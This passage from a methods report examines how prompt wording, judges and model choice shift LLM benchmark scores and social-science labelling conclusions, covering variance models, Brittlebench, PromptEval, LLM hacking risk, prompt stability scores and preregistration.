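| 5,000 | 1 | 0.6 points | 2.1 points | 45% |
| 500 | 5 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points | 93% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points | 74% |

With 5,000 items instead of 500, the interval shrinks to ±1.2 points but misses the true average more than half the time. Averaging over five prompts divides the prompt variance by five. This brings coverage close to 95% with 500 items, but with 5,000 the interval is still too narrow unless the researcher includes the prompt variance when computing it.

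Using five prompts doesn't have to take more responses than using one. The researcher can split the 5,000 items at random into five groups of 1,000 and use a different prompt for each group. In this simple example, the standard error is the same 1.1 points as when every prompt is run on all 5,000 items, with a fifth of the responses. The spread of the five group scores can also be used to estimate the full standard error, including the prompt term. Because five scores are a small sample, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives about ±3 points.

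When two models take a test with the same prompt, any effect the prompt has on both of them cancels out of the difference. What remains is the extent to which the prompt suits one model better than the other, and more items don't reduce this either. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out the same limit for LLM judges. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the true differences between the tested systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance of the judge's leanings towards particular systems, the reliability of scores from one judge can't exceed

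$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.798 for current judges, so adding more questions could not reach the conventional threshold of 0.8. The same formula applies to prompts. If models' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a prompt's effects on the models' relative scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the ceiling with one prompt is 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69. Using five prompts raises it to 0.92.

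### Total evaluation error

Messing extends this model to the whole evaluation process and calls the result *total evaluation error*. The extended model adds terms for the temperature, the language model (either the judge or the model under test), and their interactions. Messing treats items and prompts as random draws, because researchers usually want to generalize to others like them, and temperatures and models as deliberate choices.

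The researcher first runs a small pilot study that combines several items, prompts, judges and temperatures, and uses it to estimate each variance. The next step is to project the error of a larger study before paying for it. With $M$ judges, and leaving out temperature and the remaining noise, the projected variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_\alpha^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\lambda}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\phi}^2}{V}\right) + \frac{1}{V}\left(\sigma_\phi^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\phi\lambda}^2}{M}\right) + \frac{\sigma_\lambda^2}{M}$$

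where $\lambda$ stands for the judge. If the judge term is the largest, paying for a second judge helps more than paying for extra items.

Messing used 141 responses from four models on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models' responses are safe, and varied the judge and the wording of the judge's instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The main effect of the wording was below 0.5%, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. The wording shifted different judges' scores by different amounts, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average over judges.

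In the projections, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many evaluations. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs of each combination would require 120 times as many evaluations as the design with one prompt and one judge, and would reduce the standard error by only a further 5%.

MMLU needs no judge because it has an answer key. Messing tested it with 200 questions, four prompts, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts.

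These shares describe the error after averaging over four prompts. With one prompt, the prompt terms would be four times as large, and their share would rise to about 10%. If most of the prompt variance comes from main effects, their share would be roughly 40% with one prompt and 2,000 questions. So the prompt can matter in one design even if its share is small in another.

Messing also tested coverage with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. LLM judges scored 4,676 of these comparisons with several prompts. The target was the average result over all the judges and prompts in the study. An interval based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the target only 78% of the time. Coverage stayed at or above 95% when the interval included the prompt and judge terms.

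For agents, the surrounding software, or *harness*, takes the place of the prompt. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, reports intervals based only on reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals no longer separated any of the pairs.

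Developers can also exploit unmeasured prompt variance to inflate their scores. If the prompt main effect has a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer who tries 27 wordings and reports the best result gains about 4 points on average, with no change to the model. Messing chose 27 because that many private variants of Llama 4 had gone through Chatbot Arena before its launch. If a single judge with a single prompt replaced Arena's human voters, a developer who submitted 27 variants would gain 56 points on its Elo scale. Averaging over five prompts and three judges would reduce the gain to 32 points.

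However, averaging can't remove an error that all prompts share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate mathematics lessons from transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. Much of the rest was common to all the models, so averaging over more models and prompts would not have removed it.

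### Brittlebench

A much larger estimate of the prompt's share comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models. The changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and the removal of common words such as "the" and "of".
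- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context can be a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- Paraphrases by GPT-4o change the words, the sentence structure or both.

The table gives the loss of accuracy from the most harmful change in each group, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

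| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

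Word-level changes lowered the commercial models' scores about as much as the open models'. Paraphrases did little harm to most models, and all three kinds of paraphrase slightly raised the two Llama 3.1 models' scores. GPT-5 was the exception, with a loss of 5.7 points, but its results differ so much between benchmarks that the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4. It also ran with minimal reasoning, so the figures don't represent GPT-5 at its best. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning only cut its average loss from three word-level changes to 2.4 points, from 2.8.

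The results for single changes are more informative than the results for groups of changes. Claude lost 6.5 points when long runs of spaces interrupted the text, but only 0.2 when there were extra spaces around the punctuation. The typos were also more frequent than in most users' writing, because the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes, and it flagged only five (0.2%). Human experts were probably stricter. Their judgments matched GPT-5's on 94% of the examples both checked, and because GPT-5 flagged so few, most of the disagreements must be examples that only the experts flagged. A change that meets the criterion could also still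 make a question harder to read.

Some of the losses probably come from scoring, as in the studies that Hua and colleagues criticized. The models had to put their answer inside a special tag, and a program extracted it. When the prompt included worked examples and quotation marks as padding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. If the prompt had only made the questions harder, the model wouldn't have scored so far below chance, so it seems more likely that the program often found no valid answer.

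The researchers also ran two open models on tests without answer options. On HumanEval, word-level changes lowered the score of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied split words into their programs, for example using "numbe r" as a variable name, and the programs then failed to run. This failure matters to a user who needs working code, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can solve the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, added context instead raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 11.8 points.

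A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. That figure covers only the six open models and counts any swap of two neighbours as a change. The average correlation between the rankings on the original and altered tests was 0.91 for changes to the spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for changes to line breaks. Swapping one pair of neighbours in a ranking of six gives 0.94, so changing the spaces usually had little effect on the order, while changing the line breaks often had a large one. The original prompts were not rerun, so it is unclear how often the order would have changed by chance.

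### Why the estimates differ

Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single right-or-wrong answers into a part between items and a part within items:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

The first part is large if a model gets some items right and others wrong under every prompt. The second part, $V_{\text{prompt}}$, is large if the model gets the same item right under some prompts and wrong under others. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. For a model with 80% accuracy, the total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so if $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is half of the total, it is 0.08. The model would then get an item right under one of two randomly chosen prompt variants and wrong under the other in about 16% of cases, which is twice $V_{\text{prompt}}$.

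This is a different quantity from Messing's 2.7%, which is a share of the error in the average score. Changes on single items mostly cancel out in an average, and dividing the interaction by $NV$ accounts for this. *Brittlebench* also has only one run per prompt, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ includes sampling noise as well as the main effect and the interaction. Romanou and colleagues therefore call it an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

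Both figures could come from the same model. Suppose the variance between items and the variance within items are both 0.08. The prompt main effect has a standard deviation of half a point, so it contributes almost nothing to the variance within items. The table shows the prompt's share under both definitions. It uses Messing's numbers of items, prompts and runs for MMLU (200, 4 and 8), but only one model and one temperature.

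| Main source of variance within items | Share of variance in single answers (*Brittlebench*) | Share of error in the average (Messing) |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-prompt interaction | 50% | 21% |
| Sampling noise | 50% | 1.5% |

In the first row, changing the definition alone reduces the share from 50% to 21%. In the second row, the wording has hardly any effect, but a study with single runs would still attribute half of the variance to it. Claude ran at temperature 0, which should have removed most of the sampling noise. GPT-5 always samples its answers, so its share is harder to interpret.

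The choice of variants matters at least as much. Messing requires all prompts to keep the same task, content and answer format, and the four MMLU prompts did. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses then ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt. Including it and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share attributed to prompt wording from 2.7% to 70%. *Brittlebench* deliberately includes garbled text, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that harsher changes would automatically increase their measure.

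The prompt's share of the variance also depends on the total variance, as in Kunievsky and Evans's experiment. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this for a common measure of reliability. In a simulation, a judge that was wrong in 4.7% of its verdicts could have a reliability anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the responses differed in quality. The prompt's share has the same weakness. If $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.05 on two benchmarks, but the variance between items is 0.15 on one and 0.05 on the other, the prompt's share is 25% on the first and 50% on the second, even though the model is equally sensitive to the prompt on both. The prompt's shares for MMLU and GPQA in *Brittlebench*, both above one half, may therefore be high partly because the items are similar in difficulty for these models.

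Someone who wants a margin of error for a benchmark score should use the variance of the average. A user who asks one question cares more about the variance within items, because changes in a single answer don't average out. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several studies that, like Hua and colleagues', found that individual answers changed while average scores stayed stable. To make such changes visible, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting average accuracy over the wordings, the share of questions a model gets right under every wording (strict accuracy), and the share it gets right under at least one. If a model has an average accuracy of 80% but a strict accuracy of 65%, its users can't rely on many of its correct answers. Like any worst-case score, strict accuracy can be compared only between models tested on the same wordings.

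### Estimating scores for a hundred prompts

Splitting the questions among several prompt templates gives a good estimate of the average score, but not of how the score varies from template to template. Testing each of 100 templates on 1,000 questions takes 100,000 responses. If a researcher can collect only 2,000, enough to test two templates in full, and splits them evenly among all 100, each template gets 20 questions. The standard error of each template's score would then be about 10 points, so the templates would seem to differ widely even if they all worked equally well.

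PromptEval, the method introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, deals with this by combining information across templates and questions. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who answered different questions. The probability that the language model answers question $j$ correctly with template $i$ is

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

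where $\theta_i$ measures how good the template is and $\beta_j$ how difficult the question is. With $\theta_i = 1$, the model answers an easy question ($\beta_j = -1$) correctly 88% of the time and a hard one ($\beta_j = 2$) 27% of the time. A template that happened to get 20 hard questions therefore isn't penalized for its low raw score.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose which combinations to run, so that all templates get about the same number of questions and all questions appear with about the same number of templates.
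2. Fit $\theta$ and $\beta$ to the results. In the simplest versions this is an ordinary logistic regression, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
3. For each template, combine the real results on its 20 questions with the predicted probabilities for the other 980.
4. Sort the 100 estimated scores to find the median, the worst 5% and so on.

With only 20 results per template, separate estimates of $\theta_i$ would be imprecise, so PromptEval can use features of the templates, such as their embeddings, to let results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones. On MMLU, the researchers report accurate estimates of the distribution over 100 templates with as much compute as two ordinary evaluations. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) later used their data, which cover 15 open models, to calculate how uncertain each model's rank is.

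NIST AI 800-3 recommends a closely related type of model, the *generalized linear mixed model*, for estimating the abilities of language models and the difficulty of questions. NIST tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, it gave estimates similar to those from simple averages but with narrower intervals. These intervals depend on additional assumptions, and the fitted model offers some ways to check them.

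PromptEval's basic formula has no item-by-prompt interaction, so under it a template that is better for one question is better for all. This doesn't fit results like Sadrieh's, where interaction accounted for about half of the variation. Predictions for single questions can therefore be badly wrong, although some of the errors cancel in the average over 980 questions. Randomness in the answers also makes the estimates less precise, because two responses per question give little information about its difficulty.

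The estimated distribution also describes only the templates in the pool. If one person wrote all 100 templates in a similar style, the score that 95 of them exceed may be far higher than the score an inexperienced user would get.

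## How often does a change of prompt change a study's conclusion?

Social scientists often have a language model label thousands of texts and then analyse the labels. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used a language model to measure a social concept. Of the 50 measurements in these papers, 47 consisted of labelling or coding data. Readers of such a study want to know whether its conclusion is right, for instance that one group posts more hostile messages than another, so a few changed labels may not matter to them.

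### From wrong labels to a wrong conclusion

Suppose a model has to find hostile posts. It catches a share $s$ of the hostile ones and raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of the others. If the true share of hostile posts is $p$, the model will on average find a share of

$$\hat{p} = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

With $s = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ and $p = 0.4$, that is 38% instead of 40%.

If the error rates are the same in two groups, $f$ cancels out when a researcher compares them. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $s - f$, here 0.7, so a small difference may stop being statistically significant. If the model raises more false alarms in one group, perhaps because its members use more slang, $f$ no longer cancels, and the labels can create a difference that doesn't exist or reverse a real one. The table shows made-up examples with 10,000 posts per group and $s = 0.8$ in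 both.

| True shares in A and B | False-alarm rates in A and B | Shares the model finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 41.5%, 38% | Right direction, but too small (Type M error) |
| 41.5%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 39.1%, 38% | Real difference missed (Type II) |
| 40%, 40% | 10%, 15% | 38%, 41% | False positive (Type I) |
| 42%, 40% | 10%, 15% | 39.4%, 41% | Difference reversed (Type S, for "sign") |

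This problem is hard to detect from overall accuracy. In the third row, the labels are right for 86% of the posts in group A and 83% in group B. More data makes the problem worse, since the false difference of three points is significant with 10,000 posts per group (p < 0.001) but would not be with 500 (p = 0.33).

A new prompt can change $s$ and $f$. If it changes them equally in both groups, it mostly makes the difference between the groups look larger or smaller. A prompt that changes them differently in the two groups is more dangerous, and a researcher without human labels can't detect this.

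### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this problem. It defines *LLM hacking* as any case in which the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong scientific conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. The name comes from *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses of the same data until one gives a significant result. The choice of prompt affects the data themselves, before any analysis.

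Let $\phi$ be a configuration, meaning one combination of model, prompt and settings, and $\Phi$ the set of all reasonable configurations. Let $\theta^*$ be the correct conclusion and $\hat\theta(\phi)$ the conclusion that a researcher would draw with configuration $\phi$. The *risk* is the probability that a randomly chosen configuration gives a wrong conclusion:

$$\text{risk} = P_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big(\hat\theta(\phi) \neq \theta^*\big)$$

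A wrong conclusion $\theta'$ is *feasible* if $\hat\theta(\phi) = \theta'$ for at least one configuration $\phi$ in $\Phi$. Risk applies to honest researchers who pick one configuration, while feasibility determines whether someone searching for a configuration that gives $\theta'$ could find one.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, at temperature 0, and collected 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For each hypothesis, they ran a logistic regression on the human labels and the same regression on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if only one of the two regressions showed a significant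 difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random guessing | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The false positive rate is the percentage of hypotheses that led to a false positive, out of those where the human labels show no difference. The next two columns are percentages of the hypotheses where the human labels do show a difference. The overall risk weights both kinds of hypothesis equally, so for GPT-4o it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3)/2, or 31.2%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

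The best models thus gave a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but their rate of false positives was no lower than the smallest Llama's. The best models of late 2026 are far ahead of all 18 and may well do better, but the table gives little reason to expect that greater capability alone will eliminate false positives.

The 31% figure can't be applied directly to published studies based on such labels, because the researchers generated about half of the hypotheses automatically, for example by splitting the texts by a keyword, by length or at random, and published studies may test larger effects. Some of the disagreements are also minor. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's give p = 0.06, the conclusions differ although the estimates may be almost the same. Baumann and colleagues also tested whether the two estimates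 differed by more than chance, and found that they did in 61% of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions and 28% of its right ones. So roughly four in ten of the wrong conclusions could come from small shifts across the threshold. Consistent with this, the error rate rose to nearly 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05.

Accurate labels could also lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, which used eleven-year-olds' essays about their future lives, some labels had an F1 score of 93% but led to wrong conclusions half the time.

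Feasibility was much higher than risk. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one configuration produced a statistically significant difference. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one configuration failed to detect the difference, and for 68.3% at least one reversed its direction.

### Why prompt choice seems to explain so little

Baumann and colleagues also looked for the causes of wrong conclusions and found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. This seems to contradict the claim that a researcher can get almost any result by changing the configuration.

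Their regression recorded only whether a prompt included examples and whether it was detailed or short, so it can't measure the difference between two paraphrases that are both detailed and contain no examples. It also included the accuracy of the labels as a separate factor. If a better prompt leads to fewer wrong conclusions by making the labels more accurate, the regression attributes the improvement to accuracy rather than to the prompt. Accuracy did depend on the prompt, differing by more than 10 percentage points on average between the best and worst prompts for a task. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variance in whether a conclusion was wrong, so much of the rest could come from effects of particular wordings on particular hypotheses.

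But even a perfect description of the prompts could have given a share near zero, because an average over configurations doesn't show whether a bad configuration exists. Suppose there are ten prompts and ten false hypotheses, and each prompt produces one false positive, each for a different hypothesis. Every prompt then has a risk of 10%, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variance in risk. Yet a researcher who wants a significant result can get one for any of the ten hypotheses by choosing the prompt.

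A moderate risk and a large number of attempts almost guarantee high feasibility. The false positive rate averaged 29% over the 18 models. If attempts were independent, nine of them would produce at least one false positive 95% of the time ($1 - 0.71^9$). Most tasks in the study had about 90 or more configurations. These were far from independent, since they labelled the same texts and often made the same mistakes, but there were enough of them to make feasibility high anyway.

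The search covered models as well as prompts, so the abstract goes too far in attributing the 94.4% to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases". When the researchers allowed only the seven best models, the figure fell to 69.7%. A researcher restricted to one good model and a few paraphrases would have fewer options still. The study shows that a researcher has a great deal of freedom in choosing the whole configuration, of which the prompt is only one part.

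### A majority that appears under one prompt

The audit in *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) shows the prompt's effect more clearly, because it reports each model's results separately for each prompt. Three open 7-billion-parameter models labelled 280 tweets as for abortion, against it or neither, under four prompts. One prompt was neutral, one stressed safety and fairness, one described the model as a labelling function, and one let the model reason before answering. Human labellers marked 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion.

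| Prompt | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 43.9% | 43.9% | 27.9% |
| Safety | 37.1% | 46.1% | 25.0% |
| Labelling function | 38.2% | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Reasoning | 53.9% | 40.7% | 29.6% |

With Mistral, the estimated share of tweets opposing abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% across the four prompts, a net difference of 47 tweets. A researcher would have concluded that most of the tweets opposed abortion with the reasoning prompt, but not with the other three. Mistral with the reasoning prompt was the only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt that gave the right answer.

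These prompts differ in more than wording. Asking a model to avoid harm might reasonably make it more cautious, and reasoning is a different way of doing the task. But a social scientist could have chosen any of these prompts without a reviewer objecting. The larger problem is that all 12 estimates were too low, by between 14 and 43 points. Mistral's four results average 43%, so using several prompts would have made the estimate more stable but still far from the true figure.

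An accurate total can be misleading too. On another set of tweets, Zephyr's neutral prompt gave exactly the right share of hate speech, 43.0%, because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the rest. With the same error rates, the formula above gives an estimate of 28% when only 10% of the tweets are hateful.

### The Prompt Stability Score

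Before language models, researchers paid people to label texts and measured how reliable these *coders* were. Intra-coder reliability is how well one person's labels agree when that person labels the same texts twice, and inter-coder reliability is how well different people's labels agree. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) applies both ideas to prompts. The intra-prompt version of its *Prompt Stability Score* measures agreement between repeated runs of one prompt, and the inter-prompt version measures agreement between paraphrases of the researcher's prompt, which the paper's software generates. If the intra-prompt score is high and the inter-prompt score is low, the disagreement probably comes from the wording. If both are low, sampling noise may explain much of the disagreement.

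A common measure of agreement between coders is *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the labels were unrelated to the texts. Suppose two prompts each label 10 of 100 tweets as populist, and five tweets are on both lists. The prompts disagree on ten tweets, so the raw agreement is 90%. But unrelated labels with the same frequencies would disagree on about 18 tweets, so alpha is only $1 - 0.10/0.18 = 0.44$.

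The score requires no human labels, so a researcher can compute it before paying for any. Barrie and colleagues suggest that if stability stays low, the prompt may be ambiguous, the texts unsuitable or the concept badly defined. If one model is much less stable than another on the same task, the model is probably the cause.

They distinguish stability from accuracy, and treat low stability as a warning that a repeat of the analysis would probably have low accuracy. But they go too far in saying that high stability means other language models can reproduce the same classifications. Zephyr's estimates of opposition to abortion varied the least of the three models', by less than five points across the four prompts, but were the furthest from the human labels. High agreement between prompts also doesn't guarantee a stable conclusion. If two prompts disagree on 3% of the texts, and those texts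 all belong to one of the groups being compared, the disagreement could still create a significant difference.

### Conclusions that held

Many conclusions stay the same when the configuration changes. For 69.7% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one configuration of the seven best models gave a false positive, but for the other 30%, none did. None of their configurations missed the effect for 32% of the real differences.

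A change of prompt is less likely to overturn a conclusion that rests on a large effect. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. Their main error rate is the share of wrong or missing names among all names on either the real list or the model's. If the real authors are Smith, Jones and Lee, and the model names Smith and Brown, three of the four names are errors, or 75%. The error rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones, and it fell as citations rose in all three models and all eight disciplines. A new wording might well change the error rates by several points, but to remove a gap of more than 60 points, it would have to greatly reduce errors on rarely cited papers while helping little with highly cited ones.

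In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and main claim of each of 180 published studies. The model wrote its own analysis code and concluded whether the data supported the claim. The researchers used three prompts whose differences could easily have biased the results. One was neutral, one told the model to expect the claim to hold up, and one told it to be sceptical. The researchers ran each study five times per prompt and took the majority verdict.

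| Prompt | Same conclusion as the original study | Effect size close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 24% |
| Confirmatory | 82% | 24% |
| Critical | 77% | 28% |

The confirmatory prompt gave the most agreement and the critical prompt the least, as expected from biased instructions, but the differences are small. With about 170 usable studies, five percentage points correspond to eight or nine studies. More verdicts than that could have changed, because the percentages are totals and changes in opposite directions cancel out. The results were probably stable partly because the model had to compute its statistics from the data. A sceptical instruction can affect which analysis the model chooses, but it can't change the data the way a new labelling prompt does. The majority vote over five runs would also have removed some sampling noise.

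Other experiments on models are much less stable. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether models show *anchoring*, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The versions differed in the model, the instructions, the questions, the distance of the anchor and the treatment of outliers, so we can't attribute the whole range to the prompt. But a researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented their agreement as a test of robustness.

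### Human labels and statistical correction

A researcher can have people label a random sample of the texts and use their labels to correct the model's. *Design-based supervised learning*, one of the two methods of this kind that Baumann and colleagues tested, replaces each label with a corrected value. In its simplest form, this is

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

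where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's label for text $i$, $y_i$ the human label, $\pi_i$ the probability of choosing the text for human labelling, and $R_i$ is 1 if it was chosen and 0 otherwise. Suppose people label a tenth of the texts and find a hostile post that the model had labelled 0. Its corrected value is 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10, because it stands for about ten similar mistakes in the whole collection. The regression then uses the corrected values. On average they are right even if the model is badly biased.

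Correction makes the estimate less precise. If the model is wrong on 20% of texts and people label 100 of them, the standard error of the corrected share is about 4.4 points. Using the 100 human labels alone gives about 5 points when the true share is near one half, so the model's labels for thousands of other texts add very little. If the model were wrong on only 5% of texts, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, as good as roughly 500 human labels. Correction therefore improves most on human labels alone when the model is accurate.

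In the experiments, combining human and model labels without correction gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. The other method, *confidence-driven inference*, has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong. It brought false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected methods missed real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

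That last comparison is biased in favor of the human labels. The study treated the result from the full set of human labels as the correct answer, and the researchers kept tasks in which the sample made up as much as 70% of the texts. A sample that contains most of the texts will usually agree with the full set. A researcher who labeled 1,000 posts from a collection of a million would still limit false positives, but would miss many small effects that the full collection could reveal.

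### Several prompts, preregistration and multiverse analysis

Running more prompts is cheap. Baumann and colleagues spent about $520 on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to label some 145,000 texts with several prompts each, including the cost of asking the models how confident they were. But requiring two configurations to agree does little to stop someone who is looking for a particular result:

| Configurations to choose from | False positive feasible | Effect can be hidden | Effect can be reversed |
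|---|---|---|---|
| Any model and prompt | 94% | 98% | 68% |
| Seven best models | 70% | 68% | 20% |
| Seven best models, two prompts must agree | 59% | 61% | 13% |
| Seven best models, two models must agree | 61% | 62% | 15% |

For honest researchers, a few extra prompts are more useful, because they show whether a conclusion depends on the wording. A pilot study like those Messing uses for benchmarks can help researchers decide whether to spend money on more prompts or more models.

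*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. It limits what social scientists call *researcher degrees of freedom*, the choices that a researcher could make differently after seeing the results. Vaccaro argues that experiments on models need it more than most research. Studies with human participants also involve many choices, but each new attempt takes time and money, while rerunning a model with a new prompt takes seconds and costs pennies. In her template, researchers report the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for reading answers and the treatment of refusals. They also have to disclose their pilot tests. Someone who tried 15 prompts before registering one may have done nothing wrong, but readers should know, because the researcher may have chosen that prompt for producing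 the expected pattern.

Preregistration takes little effort, but it relies on researchers to be honest about those pilot tests, which outsiders cannot check. It also reduces feasibility but not risk. A researcher who commits in advance to GPT-4o and a single prompt can no longer search for a result, but still has a 31% risk of a wrong conclusion by the measure above.

*Multiverse analysis*, a form of the robustness analysis that scientists use with other models, reports the result under every defensible combination of choices. With seven models and five prompts, this means running 35 regressions instead of one. Readers can then see whether the effect appears in all 35 or in only three, which a less careful paper might have reported without the rest. Reporting every result also makes it harder for researchers to hide that they searched for a combination that gave the result they wanted.

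The 35 regressions are not independent evidence, so their results need careful interpretation. When there was no real difference, the seven best models gave false positives 27% of the time on average. Nine or ten significant results out of 35 would therefore not be unusual even without a real difference, and a paper shouldn't present them as partial support. For about 5% of the hypotheses without a real difference, every configuration of the seven best models still found a significant one. A multiverse analysis would have looked convincing in these cases, and only human labels could have revealed the mistake. For about 10% of the real differences, no configuration led to the right conclusion.

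### Who decides which prompts are defensible?

A multiverse analysis depends on the list of defensible choices, just as a claim of robustness depends on the set of prompt variants. Researchers currently draw up that list mostly without firm rules. Desai and colleagues found three ways of justifying a prompt: following the instructions for human coders, reusing a prompt or technique from earlier work, and testing a few candidates. None guarantees a good prompt. Instructions that work for people may not work for a model, a prompt that worked on one dataset may fail on another, and testing finds only the best of the candidates the researcher thought of. For 29 of the 50 measurements, the papers didn't define the concept beyond a word or short phrase. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was offensive without defining the term. Without a definition, it is hard to judge whether another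 wording would measure the same concept.

Baumann and colleagues had to make this decision too. They took prompts from earlier studies where they could, wrote others from the instructions for human coders, and had OpenAI's o3 model paraphrase some of them. They checked the paraphrases by hand and dropped any combination of model and prompt that gave unusable answers for more than 1% of texts. Other equally sensible rules would have given a different risk.

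Human labels offer a partial solution. Researchers could define the concept, set a minimum accuracy in advance, and include every prompt that reaches it on a sample labelled by people. This at least prevents them from choosing prompts by their effect on the conclusion. The sample has to be large enough. One paper in the survey compared its labels with human ones for only 50 of 68,000 posts, and the papers reported no validation for eight of the survey's 50 measurements. The sample should also cover each group in the comparison, because a prompt can be accurate overall and still make more mistakes in one group than in the other.

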